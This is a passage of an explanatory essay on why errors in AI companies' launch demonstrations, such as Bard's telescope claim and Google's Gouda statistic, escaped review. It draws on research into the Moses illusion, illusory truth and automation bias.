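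Google made 50 advertisements for the 2025 Super Bowl, and one of them, about Gouda, became known for a false number. That is close to the result expected in the example with a fairly good review, but a lower initial error rate and no review would give the same result. If only 0.6 percent of the 200 claims were wrong and nobody checked them, the expected number of published errors would again be 1.2, and the chance of at least one would again be 70 percent. A single public error is therefore very weak evidence about how much checking was done.

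Real errors are less independent than this. Bing's answer about Gap, for example, contained several. When errors cluster, the same average number of errors is concentrated in fewer advertisements, so a completely clean set is more likely.

A reviewer may also check only some of the claims. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) models an auditor who draws a few claims at random from a document and passes it if all of them have support. In the model, the auditor never misjudges a claim, so a false claim gets through only if it isn't drawn. An auditor who draws five claims will pass a document containing one false claim half the time if the document has ten claims, and about 94 percent of the time if it has 80.

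Spot checks could explain an isolated error in a long launch post with tables of scores. They are a poor explanation for the Bard animation, which had only three short answers to read, and for Bing's summary of Gap's accounts. Brereton compared eight lines of that summary with Gap's report and found that six were wrong or unsupported. Someone who checked two of the eight at random would have had only a 1 in 28 chance of picking the two sound ones.

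### Why the public finds what a small team did not

Suppose five people review an advertisement, and each has a 20 percent chance of noticing a particular error. If they work independently, all five will miss it about a third of the time. Then 100,000 people see the advertisement, and each has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of noticing the error and posting about it. On average, ten viewers will post about it, and the chance that none will is about 1 in 22,000.

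A large audience also includes people who know things a marketing team probably doesn't. Macintosh had photographed a planet outside the solar system, and Brereton studied search engines for a living. So an error found by outsiders doesn't by itself prove that the review was careless.

How much knowledge the discovery took is better evidence. Nobody needed special training to see that the bars in OpenAI's GPT-5 charts did not fit their labels, or that Copilot was recommending the setting already in use. In those two cases a single attentive reviewer would have had a good chance, and the size of the audience is a weaker excuse. The telescope error lies somewhere in between. Few people know offhand which telescope first photographed such a planet, but Digital Trends' *Oops — Google Bard AI demo is disproven by the first search result* points out how easy the answer was to find. (Search results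 can change once an error is in the news, so a search a week earlier might have been less helpful.)

Audiences also miss errors. Brereton's findings on Bing took about a week to reach the news, even though the technology press was covering Bing heavily at the time. Less prominent demonstrations may contain errors that no one has found yet.

### Three rival explanations

An error may appear in a published demonstration because no one checked the fact, because someone checked it and missed the error, or because someone noticed the error and the vendor published it anyway. Each of these would leave different evidence.

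| Explanation | Evidence it would leave |
|---|---|
| No one checked | No person responsible for facts; no source on file for the claim; reviewers' comments that deal only with other matters |
| Someone noticed, and the vendor published anyway | A message that points out the error; a workaround in the footage; a caveat or defense written in advance |
| Someone checked and missed it | A sign-off or source next to the claim; other errors corrected in earlier drafts; a checker who can describe what they looked at |

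Most of the evidence of why an error slipped through would be in companies' internal files. Outsiders have only the finished demonstrations, the vendors' statements and some leaks. A single case can also have more than one explanation, since a presenter might notice a problem that the people approving the video never looked for.

The Copilot advertisement offers the best evidence that someone noticed the error, because the presenter passed over the recommended setting and chose 200 percent. In *Microsoft's latest ad proves how useless Copilot on Windows 11 actually is*, Neowin describes this as an apparent attempt to work around the mistake and asks why nobody filmed the scene again. That is a natural reading, but the script may have called for 200 percent from the start because the change would be easier to see on camera, or the presenter may have wanted bigger text. Even if he noticed the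 mistake, Microsoft's staff may not have. Unused takes, or messages between him and the company, would help show who noticed.

**Bard.** The evidence about Bard points more toward a missing check, though it is indirect. Business Insider India's *Google workers call Bard AI announcement 'rushed', 'botched'* (2023) describes posts on Memegen, an internal Google forum, in the days after the announcement. One employee complained to chief executive Sundar Pichai that "the Bard launch and the layoffs were rushed, botched, and myopic." Another described Google as rushing Bard to market "in a panic." The posts are good evidence that some employees were unhappy and felt Google had hurried. But neither employee claimed to know who had reviewed the telescope answer, and the first was also angry about job cuts.

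Elias (2023), in *Google execs tell employees in testy all-hands meeting*, reports that a few weeks later Google staff submitted the question "What really happened?" and asked for candid thoughts about what had gone wrong. Pichai passed the question to Jack Krawczyk, Bard's product lead, who replied that Bard had not launched yet and that Google was still testing it, but did not address the error. Elias also reports that after the announcement, Google's leaders asked all employees to spend a few hours testing Bard and rewriting its wrong answers. This shows that Google could organize a large check, but it doesn't show whether anyone had done even a small one before the announcement.

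Someone may have checked the number in the Gouda advertisement and been misled. Dischler defended the answer as "grounded in the Web," according to Android Authority's *Sounded Gouda, but wasn't* (2025), and some websites did give the same statistic. The Verge found one that was full of unsourced text. A reviewer who stopped at such a page could have approved the claim in good faith. However, Dischler spoke after Hake complained, and Google may have found those websites only then.

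OpenAI's revised Astra scores are the only case in which the vendor said it had checked. Before the launch, journalists received a draft that gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6 percent, lower than the score in the published post. When Forlini asked about the difference, a spokesperson said, "We always verify evals before publication." But the hallucination rate changed twice after the post first appeared. If the temporary figure of 2 percent was a mistake, it probably got past a check. Forlini also reports that separate research teams calculate the scores and send them to a central team for publication. The central team may be able to confirm that it copied a number correctly, but not that the number was right.

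The other cases offer less evidence. In the explanation quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT*, Altman blamed tired staff for the errors in the GPT-5 charts but did not say whether anyone had reviewed the slides. An editor must at least have read the harmful sentence in Google's film-camera video to highlight it, but may not have checked whether it was correct.

Microsoft said it expected Bing to make mistakes during the preview period. This raises the further possibility that a vendor knows its product makes errors and releases a demonstration without looking for them. Such a vendor accepts the risk of an error, which is different from overlooking a particular error or knowingly publishing one. This fits the first explanation best, but it makes the missing check look more like a choice than an oversight.

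### Deadlines, reshoots and the share price

Google announced Bard one day before Microsoft's Bing event, and Gordon reports that employees complained the company had rushed to be first. At the March meeting, Pichai gave a different reason for the timing. He said Google was about to share Bard with outside testers, "things could leak," and the company wanted to present the product in its own words first. Both reasons may be true, and either would have left less time for checking.

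The pressure continued after Bard's public release that March. The Information reported that Google could complete a legal review of a new Bard feature within a day, and that features that might once have taken a quarter to prepare were taking a week. The report is about the product rather than its advertising, but the same rivalry affected both.

Google and Microsoft also had reasons to be cautious, because both had reputations to protect. Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, said the company had hesitated to announce a chatbot because of the risk of wrong or toxic answers.

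Reshooting costs money and may mean missing a release date, particularly when a vendor has hired a presenter or built a campaign around a sporting event. None of the vendors has disclosed what a new take would have cost. Corrections were possible once the public had complained, since Google changed the Gouda advertisement before the game and Humane promised a new version of its video. Before publication, however, an employee who holds up a launch causes an immediate and visible problem, whereas the error may never be noticed, and if it is, the whole company shares the embarrassment. That could lead people to let a doubtful line pass, although there is no direct evidence that anyone did so in these cases.

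The $100 billion fall in Alphabet's market value may have had causes other than the telescope error, which is often blamed for it. The fall came a day after Microsoft's Bing presentation and on the same day as Google's Paris event. Coulter attributed the selloff both to the error and to an event that "failed to dazzle," amid worry that Google was losing ground to Microsoft. The headline of CNBC's *Alphabet shares fall 7% following Google's A.I. event* (2023) mentions only the event. Elias took the fall as a sign that investors had hoped for more from Google.

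The reaction was certainly strong. Coulter and Bensinger report in *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad* that trading volume was nearly three times its recent average. But a day's total cannot separate the causes. A minute-by-minute record of the price between the first Reuters report and the start of the Paris event would be more informative, though investors might still have been reacting to the error as a sign of a deeper problem with Google's technology. The loss was also a drop in the value of shareholders' stock at that day's prices, not money that Google had to pay.

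Vendors may have learned from the episode whatever caused the fall, since a headline about a $100 billion mistake gives any launch team a reason to check its facts. Google later published the film-camera advice and the Gouda statistic. Those two errors don't prove that it failed to become more careful, because nobody outside the company knows how many demonstrations it released in between or how many mistakes its staff caught.

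## Why does a wrong answer look right to the person checking it?

People often fail to notice a false statement even when they know the fact that contradicts it. In 1981, the psychologists Erickson and Mattson demonstrated this with the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Most people answer "two," although in the Bible Noah took the animals aboard. This oversight became known as the Moses illusion.

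In *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020) showed participants one question at a time, for five seconds each, after warning them that some questions might contain a mistake. Participants still answered the altered questions as if nothing were wrong 52.3 percent of the time, averaged over only four questions. For the ark question alone, the figure was 80 percent, according to an article on the website Brewminate, and those participants could later say who had really taken the animals. In a second experiment, people judged whether statements were true instead of answering questions, and the average fell to 26.5 percent.

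### Why a rough match is enough

The leading explanation is that readers stop comparing a sentence with what they remember once enough of it fits. Song and Schwarz (2008) point out in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* that Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures who received commands from God related to water. The illusion disappears when the question names Nixon instead of Moses.

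Büttner (2002), in *Moses and the Ark*, tabulates two decades of such experiments, several of which show that people miss a wrong name more often when it resembles the right one. Van Oostendorp and de Mul found that participants missed 29 percent of the wrong names that were closely related to the right one, but only 16 percent of the more distant ones. Shafto and MacKay's participants responded correctly to 91 percent of questions when the wrong name was unrelated to the right one, 70 percent when it was related in meaning, and 51 percent when it was similar in both meaning and sound.

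People are also more likely to miss an error when it fits the surrounding story. Barton and Sanford asked people where the survivors of a crash should be buried. Depending on the wording, 26 to 46 percent noticed that survivors would not need burying when the question described a plane crash, compared with 73 to 93 percent when it described a bicycle crash. A plane crash brings dead passengers to mind, so a question about burial seems natural.

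People are also more likely to miss a wrong word when the sentence emphasizes something else. In a French experiment by Brédart and Modolo, they missed 34.1 percent of wrong words in that case, compared with 9.2 percent when the sentence singled out the wrong word, as in "It was Moses who took two animals of each kind."

This last result may help explain the Bard error. The user had asked about new discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope, so a reader would naturally have focused on the discovery in Bard's answer and taken for granted that Webb had made it.

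### Knowledge, warnings and money

Speckmann and Unkelbach tested whether people notice the mistake but politely answer the question they think the experimenter meant. Every question came with four answers, one of which was that it could not be answered, so participants could point out an error without being impolite. In the first experiment, 98 students still gave the mistaken answer to 49 percent of the altered questions.

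The second experiment tested whether ignorance explained the mistakes. After 200 online participants finished the quiz, the researchers asked them directly for each fact, such as which biblical figure took the animals on the ark. Participants knew roughly 73 percent of the facts. Counting only the questions whose facts a participant knew barely lowered the rate of mistaken answers, from 54 to 52 percent.

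A third experiment, with 315 students, tested the effect of motivation. The best-paid group could earn up to €12 on top of a €4 fee, gaining 30 cents for each right answer and losing 30 cents for each wrong one. These students gave mistaken answers to about 40 percent of the altered questions, compared with 48 percent among students who earned nothing extra. They correctly rejected about 45 percent of the altered questions and wrongly rejected about 11 percent of the sound ones. A 45 percent detection rate would be poor for a reviewer, though some of these students did not know the relevant facts.

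Having a fact fresh in mind does little to help people spot a wrong word. Reder and Kusbit had some participants study the relevant facts shortly before the quiz. According to Büttner's table, those participants missed 31 percent of the distortions, compared with 35 percent for those who had not studied. Studying did make people faster and more accurate overall.

Other conditions help more. Van Jaarsveld, Dijkstra and Hermans cut the share of missed errors from 32.9 to 18.3 percent by stressing accuracy instead of a balance of accuracy and speed. Kamas, Reder and Ayers found that people who only had to watch for distortions responded correctly to 62 percent of distorted questions, compared with 40 percent for people who also had to answer the questions. Büttner notes that part of this gain probably came from people being more willing to call any question wrong, which would also produce more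 false alarms.

Expertise also reduces the Moses illusion, according to Speckmann and Unkelbach. They cite Cantor and Marsh's *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion* (2017), which tested whether people overlook errors in their own field as they do in others. A vendor might therefore catch more errors by showing an astronomy answer to an astronomer than by urging its marketing staff to read carefully.

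These experiments show that people can read a sentence containing an error and let it pass even when they know the correct fact. But the experiments used short trivia questions that researchers had altered on purpose, and participants could not look anything up, so the percentages do not predict how many errors a company's reviewers would miss.

### Does harder-to-read text help?

If smooth reading encourages people to accept a rough match, text that is harder to read might make them more careful. Song and Schwarz tested this by printing the ark question in either plain black Arial or a gray script font. Of the 17 students who saw the plain version, 15 answered "two" (88 percent), compared with 8 of the 15 who saw the script (53 percent). In a second experiment, they asked 60 students what had swallowed Joshua, though the biblical figure was Jonah. The share who named a whale or fish fell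 from 47 percent in plain type to 23 percent in the script font.

In the first experiment, the harder font also lowered accuracy on a question that contained no error. When asked which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate, banks and pocket knives, 88 percent of students correctly said Switzerland in the easier font, but only 53 percent did in the harder one. The harder font seems to have made students less willing to trust their first thought, whether it was right or wrong.

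*Replication of Fluency and the detection of misleading questions* (Allen, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) repeated the first experiment online with 52 people. Among the 51 analyzed, 92 percent of those shown the plain font answered "two", compared with 69 percent of those shown the script (p = 0.04). This supports the original finding, but only 144 people took part in the three experiments combined.

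Larger tests on other tasks have found no benefit from hard-to-read type. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (2015) pools a well-known experiment on counterintuitive math problems with 16 attempts to repeat it, and finds that the type had no effect on how many people solved them. Many Labs 2, a large replication project, tested the same idea on logic puzzles. According to FORRT's *Overcoming intuition*, an entry in a database of replications, the difference between the two groups' averages was −0.03 standard deviations, compared with 0.64 in the original study. These failures make Song and Schwarz's general theory less convincing, but they don't refute their result, because spotting a wrong name is a different task from solving a logic puzzle.

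### Ease, repetition and the feeling of truth

The Moses illusion concerns facts that readers know. Reviewers also meet claims they know nothing about, and then they may rely on how a claim feels. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 students 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen, some in easy-to-read colors such as red and others in harder-to-read ones such as yellow. Students judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance and the hard-to-read ones true at chance level. The effect was small (d = 0.13). If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen easy-to-read statement would seem truer than a randomly chosen hard-to-read one about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect.

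Even this small effect is in doubt. *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) reports two online studies in which people read high-contrast statements faster but did not judge them any truer. After combining these results with earlier ones, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect of color contrast may be less robust than researchers had thought.

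The evidence for repetition is much stronger. People tend to rate a statement as truer when they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects, they estimated the effect at g = 0.37 (95 percent confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44), where g is a statistic similar to d. On the same bell-curve assumption, a repeated statement would seem truer than a new one about 60 percent of the time. The effect size varied considerably between studies.

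In one experiment, participants rated even highly implausible statements, such as "Elephants run faster than cheetahs," as somewhat truer after seeing them five times. They still rated them below the midpoint of the scale, and about half of the participants showed no effect or the opposite effect.

Fazio and colleagues (2015) found that repetition made statements seem truer even when participants knew the relevant facts. They proposed that people first rely on how easy a statement feels to process, and search their memory only when that feeling of ease is absent. The alternative is that people search their memory first and rely on the feeling only when they find nothing.

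The order greatly affects how often a reader accepts a false statement. Let K be the probability that a reader who searches memory for the contradicting fact finds it, F the probability that the feeling of ease leads the reader to answer "true," and G the probability that the reader guesses "true" when neither memory nor ease helps.

- If knowledge comes first, the reader accepts a false statement with probability (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G].
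- If ease comes first, the probability is F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G.

A well-informed reader with K = 0.9, F = 0.2 and G = 0.5 would accept 6 percent of false statements if knowledge comes first and 24 percent if ease does. With no feeling of ease (F = 0), both formulas give 5 percent.

*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) challenges the view that people rely on ease before knowledge. Its reanalysis of earlier data lets K be lower for false statements than for true ones, because a false sentence is a poorer reminder of the fact that contradicts it. With that change, the two accounts fit the earlier data about equally well. Two new experiments in the paper, with 324 people, were designed to separate the accounts, and they favored knowledge coming first. If that is correct, firmly knowing a fact protects a reviewer well against a polished falsehood about it, while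 a reviewer who lacks that knowledge has no such protection.

Relying on ease is often reasonable. People mostly try to tell the truth, and a fact has one true version but many false ones, so a familiar claim is more likely to be true than an unfamiliar one. The habit can also change. Unkelbach (2007) gave people feedback on easy statements, always showing the true ones in faint colors and the false ones in strong colors. Afterward, they were more likely to call an unfamiliar statement true when it appeared in a faint color.

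### Why language-model errors are hard to see

When a person writes clumsily or answers vaguely, it can suggest that they do not know the subject. This clue is much less useful with a language model, because its false sentences are as polished as its true ones. Cossio (2025) notes in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* that models often give no sign that they have made something up.

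Models also tend to make the sort of error used in the Moses experiments. Because a model picks probable words, its wrong words are likely to be closely related to the right ones. In the demonstrations, Bard credited one telescope with another's achievement, and Humane's AI Pin answered a question about an upcoming eclipse with the location for an earlier one. SearchGPT gave the dates of a box-office closure as the dates of a festival, and Bing labeled Gap's unadjusted gross margin as the adjusted one. Each answer was of the right kind, so it would have seemed correct to a reader who checked only for a rough match.

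Cossio separates *intrinsic* hallucinations, which contradict material the model was given, from *extrinsic* ones, which conflict with its training data or with reality. Bing's errors in summarizing Gap's accounts were intrinsic because they contradicted the report it was given, while Bard's telescope claim was extrinsic. Someone who reads only the answer cannot see either kind, because the document or fact it contradicts is not on the screen.

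A longer explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people answers from language models with explanations of different lengths and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra text did not make the answers more accurate. They were judging answers to test questions rather than approving material for publication, but a product reviewer faces a similar judgment.

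Length probably doesn't explain why the error in Bard's answer was missed, because that answer was only a few lines long. Length better explains the missed errors in Bing's answers about Gap and Lululemon, because rows of specific figures look like the result of careful work.

### How selection leaves the subtle errors

By choosing which outputs to show, vendors change the mix of errors that remain. Suppose staff produce 100 drafts of an answer. Ten contain a conspicuous error, such as a garbled sentence, ten contain a subtle one, such as naming the wrong telescope, and the other 80 are correct. A reviewer discards nine of the drafts with conspicuous errors, two of those with subtle errors and none of the correct ones.

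| Stage | Correct | Conspicuous error | Subtle error | Share with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | 80 | 10 | 10 | 20% |
| After one review | 80 | 1 | 8 | 10.1% |
| After a second, equally good review | 80 | 0.1 | 6.4 | 7.5% |

The first review halves the share of drafts with an error. But subtle errors, which were half of all errors at the start, are now eight of the nine errors that remain. The reviewer sees the bad drafts disappear and may reasonably feel that the rest are safe.

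The first review removed 11 of the 20 faulty drafts (55 percent), but the second removes on average only 2.5 of the remaining 9 (28 percent). The second figure would be even lower if the second reviewer tended to miss the same subtle errors as the first.

Vendors review drafts to find the most impressive one as well as to throw out bad ones, and a false claim can be more impressive than the truth. "The very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system makes a better advertisement than a picture of one more planet. Suppose that staff in the example are twice as likely to pick each of the eight subtly wrong drafts as each of the others. The chance of publishing an error then rises from 10.1 percent to 17 in 97, or 17.5 percent, which cancels most of the benefit of the first review. Nobody has measured whether launch teams have such a preference, although developers who train models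 on people's ratings face a similar risk.

How subtle an error is depends on the reader. Bard's mistake was obvious to astronomers such as Bruce Macintosh. A vendor can therefore make some subtle errors easier to spot by changing who reads the drafts.

### How well this explains the known cases

The telescope and eclipse answers fit this account well because both were fluent and on topic, and nothing on the screen contradicted them. Few people would have known either fact offhand, so anyone who read these answers probably didn't know the fact and accepted a plausible sentence. That means they are not clear examples of the Moses illusion, which requires a reader who knows the right answer. The same goes for SearchGPT's festival dates.

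Google's film-camera advice is closer to the Moses illusion. Many people who have used film know that light ruins it, but opening the back is also a normal step once a finished roll is rewound. However, someone highlighted that line in the video. Brédart and Modolo's participants rarely missed an error when the sentence drew attention to it, so the person who highlighted the advice may not have known that light ruins film.

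Repetition may have made the false statistic in the Gouda advertisement look right. The claim that Gouda makes up more than half of the world's cheese consumption had been on the shop's website for years and appeared on other sites too, and the owner had probably seen it many times before the advertisement. There is no evidence that this is why he or Google accepted it, and the claim might have looked doubtful to anyone who thought about mozzarella or cheddar.

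Polish does not explain why the errors in OpenAI's GPT-5 charts were missed, because anyone who compares a misdrawn bar with its label can see the mistake. The error in Microsoft's Copilot advertisement was also visible, because the screen showed that the recommended setting was already in use.

In the worked example, an unreviewed draft has a 10 percent chance of containing a conspicuous error, while a draft that has passed one review has a chance of about 1 percent. A conspicuous error in a published demonstration is therefore about nine times as likely if nobody reviewed it. For subtle errors, the chances are 10 and 9 percent, so finding one is almost no evidence of whether a review took place. The numbers are invented, so the exact ratio is too, but the errors in the GPT-5 charts do suggest a missing or very hurried check, which is consistent with Altman's account of exhausted staff.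 The telescope error could easily have survived a sincere review.

Conspicuous errors account for only two of the eight demonstrations with clear mistakes. Their true share is probably even lower, because subtle errors are more likely to be missing from the public record. Viewers can spot a misdrawn bar on a chart at once, but someone had to call a festival's box office to catch SearchGPT's mistake.

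## Do people check less when a machine did the work?

In the Moses experiments, people overlooked errors in sentences that other people had written. A reviewer who knows that a machine wrote the sentence may have another reason to let it pass, since the machine is usually right. Psychologists call the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself *automation bias*. A closely related problem is *complacency*, where people monitor a system too little because it seldom fails.

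Both can lead to commission errors, in which a person acts on wrong advice from the system, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem that the system did not flag. Someone who approved Bard's telescope claim because they trusted Bard would have made a commission error. Someone who relied on Bing's list of bars, and so never noticed that it left out El Almacen's history as a gay bar, would have made an omission error.

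### The flight-simulator experiment

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both kinds of error in an experiment published in 1999. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes it as the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help.

Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, describes the study. Eighty students each used a simple flight simulator for eight sessions of just over eight minutes. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on the map, which happened 100 times in all.

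Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The researchers told them that the aid could miss events or give faulty information, but that the gauges and map were always accurate. The aid was right about 88 events, gave no message about six and gave a wrong instruction about the other six.

| Events | Average correct, with the aid | Average correct, without it |
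|---|---|---|
| 88 where the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 where the aid gave no message | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 where the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | About 6 (the remainder of the total) |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the events it failed to announce. Students without it missed only 3 percent of the same events, so the gauges and map were evidently easy to read for anyone who looked. Students with the aid also followed 65 percent of its six wrong instructions, although their instruments showed the errors. Only one student followed none of the six, and 23 percent followed them all.

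These students didn't check the aid enough, even though they underestimated its reliability. On average, they estimated that it announced 81 percent of events, when the true figure was 94 percent.

Their sense of responsibility may be a better explanation. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more omission errors (r = 0.44) and more commission errors (r = 0.66), where r = 1 would be a perfect correlation. Those who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors, but which caused which is unclear, because someone who checks the gauges will also discover more wrong instructions.

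In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka tried several ways to make people check. Telling them they *must* verify each instruction did not significantly reduce commission errors, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to every message. Explaining automation bias beforehand reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but had no effect on omission errors.

Professional pilots made the same kind of mistake. On simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, the researchers programmed the warning system to report an engine fire that did not exist. They had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would also show a real fire. According to Aviation Today, nearly all of the pilots shut down an engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterward, the same pilots wrote that the warning message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

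### Where the attention goes

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) explain both complacency and automation bias in terms of attention. A person with several things to do looks less often at whatever the machine is handling. This explains well the omission errors in the flight simulator, where students had a continuous joystick task and nothing prompted them to check a gauge when the aid gave no message. But even if the aid freed up attention, the students' tracking was no more accurate than that of the unaided group.

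Commission errors are harder to explain this way, because a wrong instruction still directs a person to the right part of the screen. Experiments on automated aids suggest that the person may not check all the evidence, may see it but give it too little weight, or may look at it without taking it in.

PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes a hospital error that appears to be a case of giving evidence too little weight. The error involved Dilantin, a seizure drug, and diltiazem, a heart drug with a similar name. A pharmacy worker accepted diltiazem as the correct drug in the ordering system. A nurse later noticed that the display on the automated dispensing cabinet did not match the handwritten entry on the patient's medication record, but trusted the display.

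Like a fact-checker, the nurse had already compared two sources and spotted a difference. Putting the source document next to an AI's answer would help a reviewer who had not looked at the evidence, but not one who assumes the computer is right whenever the two disagree.

### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

Much of the research on automation bias comes from medicine, because hospitals use software to suggest diagnoses and treatments. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed 74 studies. Most research showed that clinicians performed better overall with such software, but Goddard and colleagues warned that people often fail to recognize the new errors it introduces. According to PSQH's summary of the review, clinicians dropped their own correct decisions for wrong advice 6 to 11 percent of the time.

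That is far below the 65 percent in the flight simulator. One likely reason is that these clinicians had already reached a decision and could compare the advice with it. The students had a joystick to handle and could press the button without forming a view of their own.

Studies have found much larger effects when clinicians see the software's answer while deciding. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

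| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. These figures do not predict error rates in hospitals, since the AI was simulated and gave wrong suggestions for 30 percent of the later mammograms. The comparison is also with cases where the suggestion was right, rather than cases with no suggestion, so the difference includes the benefit of correct suggestions.

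Rating a mammogram takes judgment, and the radiologist can't look up the answer. Most of the vendors' demonstrations involved facts that can be looked up, so automation bias would matter there mainly by making people less likely to look them up.

Language models can also mislead physicians. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomized trial in which physicians using a state-of-the-art model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses when the model was wrong. It is less clear whether language models mislead people more than older software that gives only a category or a number. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but notes that none of the studies it identified tested this directly.

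Studies cited in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggest why people might check a machine's work less. Users took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that an answer was accurate. Bing's answers in Microsoft's demonstration were fluent and full of citations. The paper also describes a longer-term concern that heavy use of AI weakens people's critical thinking, which researchers have given names such as "cognitive surrender."

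### Programmers who oversee a coding agent

A launch team's work is more like reviewing an AI's finished work than responding to a warning light. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of review in two stages.

They first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its output without evaluating it carefully. Several said they checked less as the AI kept succeeding. "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless," one told them. Some had skipped checks deliberately because a task was unimportant. Others realized they hadn't checked carefully only after something went wrong. One user, for example, discovered that an AI had cited an article that did not exist.

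The researchers then watched 36 people use an AI coding agent for six short programming tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it had an error that made an automatic check fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the last two, it had a silent defect, an error that the check did not catch. The instructions explained that the check covered only basic functions and that passing it did not guarantee correct code.

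One task was to calculate a customer's running total from approved, refunded and canceled charges. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the error, because the total should then be zero, but rerunning the example supplied with the task might not have.

Participants fixed the silent defect in only 28 (39 percent) of the 71 tasks with a recorded outcome. The researchers traced how far each review got.

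| How far the review got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic check alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Looked into a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognizing it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 37 of the 43 unsuccessful tasks, participants went beyond the automatic check, but in 23 of those they never tested anything specific to the task. One participant said of the supplied tests, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct." Others asked the agent to check its own code. A vendor could therefore truthfully say that someone had reviewed an answer, even if that person had only confirmed that it loaded properly and read well.

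The participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had succeeded. In 34 of the 43 unsuccessful tasks, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The time they spent was a better guide. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although finding and fixing a defect itself takes time.

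A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. When a silent defect came right after a task with a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive rather than conclusive.

The study cannot show that people check *less* because a machine did the work, since nobody in it reviewed code by a human programmer. The radiologists' experiment has the same limitation, because every suggestion supposedly came from an AI. Only the flight-simulator experiment compares people with and without a machine, and it tested monitoring rather than proofreading. To isolate the effect on proofreading, researchers would need to give people the same text with errors in it, telling half of them that a colleague wrote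 it and the other half that an AI did.

### Can another AI do the checking?

A vendor might try to avoid human automation bias by using a second language model as the reviewer, but language models can also rely too much on other software. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked models to look for security flaws in code, with notes from an automated code analyzer. Some notes were deliberately false, listing a missing safety check as present or an existing one as missing.

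False assurances lowered the models' detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy and often raised it, because the models searched for the safety check and found it.

If the same is true of factual claims, a model might examine a statistic less closely when it is marked "verified against the web" than when it is marked "this looks wrong." Liu and Gao tested only code, so this is a guess. Still, the possibility is a reason for vendors to be careful about telling an AI reviewer that claims have already been checked.

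### When trusting the machine is reasonable

Automation bias is a drawback of relying on something that is often useful. In the flight simulator, students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the events it got right and about six fewer on the 12 events it missed or got wrong. If all mistakes are equally serious, the students were better off with the aid. They would have been worse off if a mistake on those 12 events were more than about 1.8 times as serious as one on the other events (11.2 divided by 6.2).

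BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. AI raised their accuracy from 87.2 to 96.4 percent. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias, which would be less than 2 percent of all readings. Clinicians who refused to use the AI because of those mistakes would have made many more mistakes overall.

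Launch demonstrations are different because trusting a draft saves a few minutes, while a single false sentence can become the main news about a product. It was reasonable to have Bard draft an answer, but not to put that answer in an advertisement without checking the facts.

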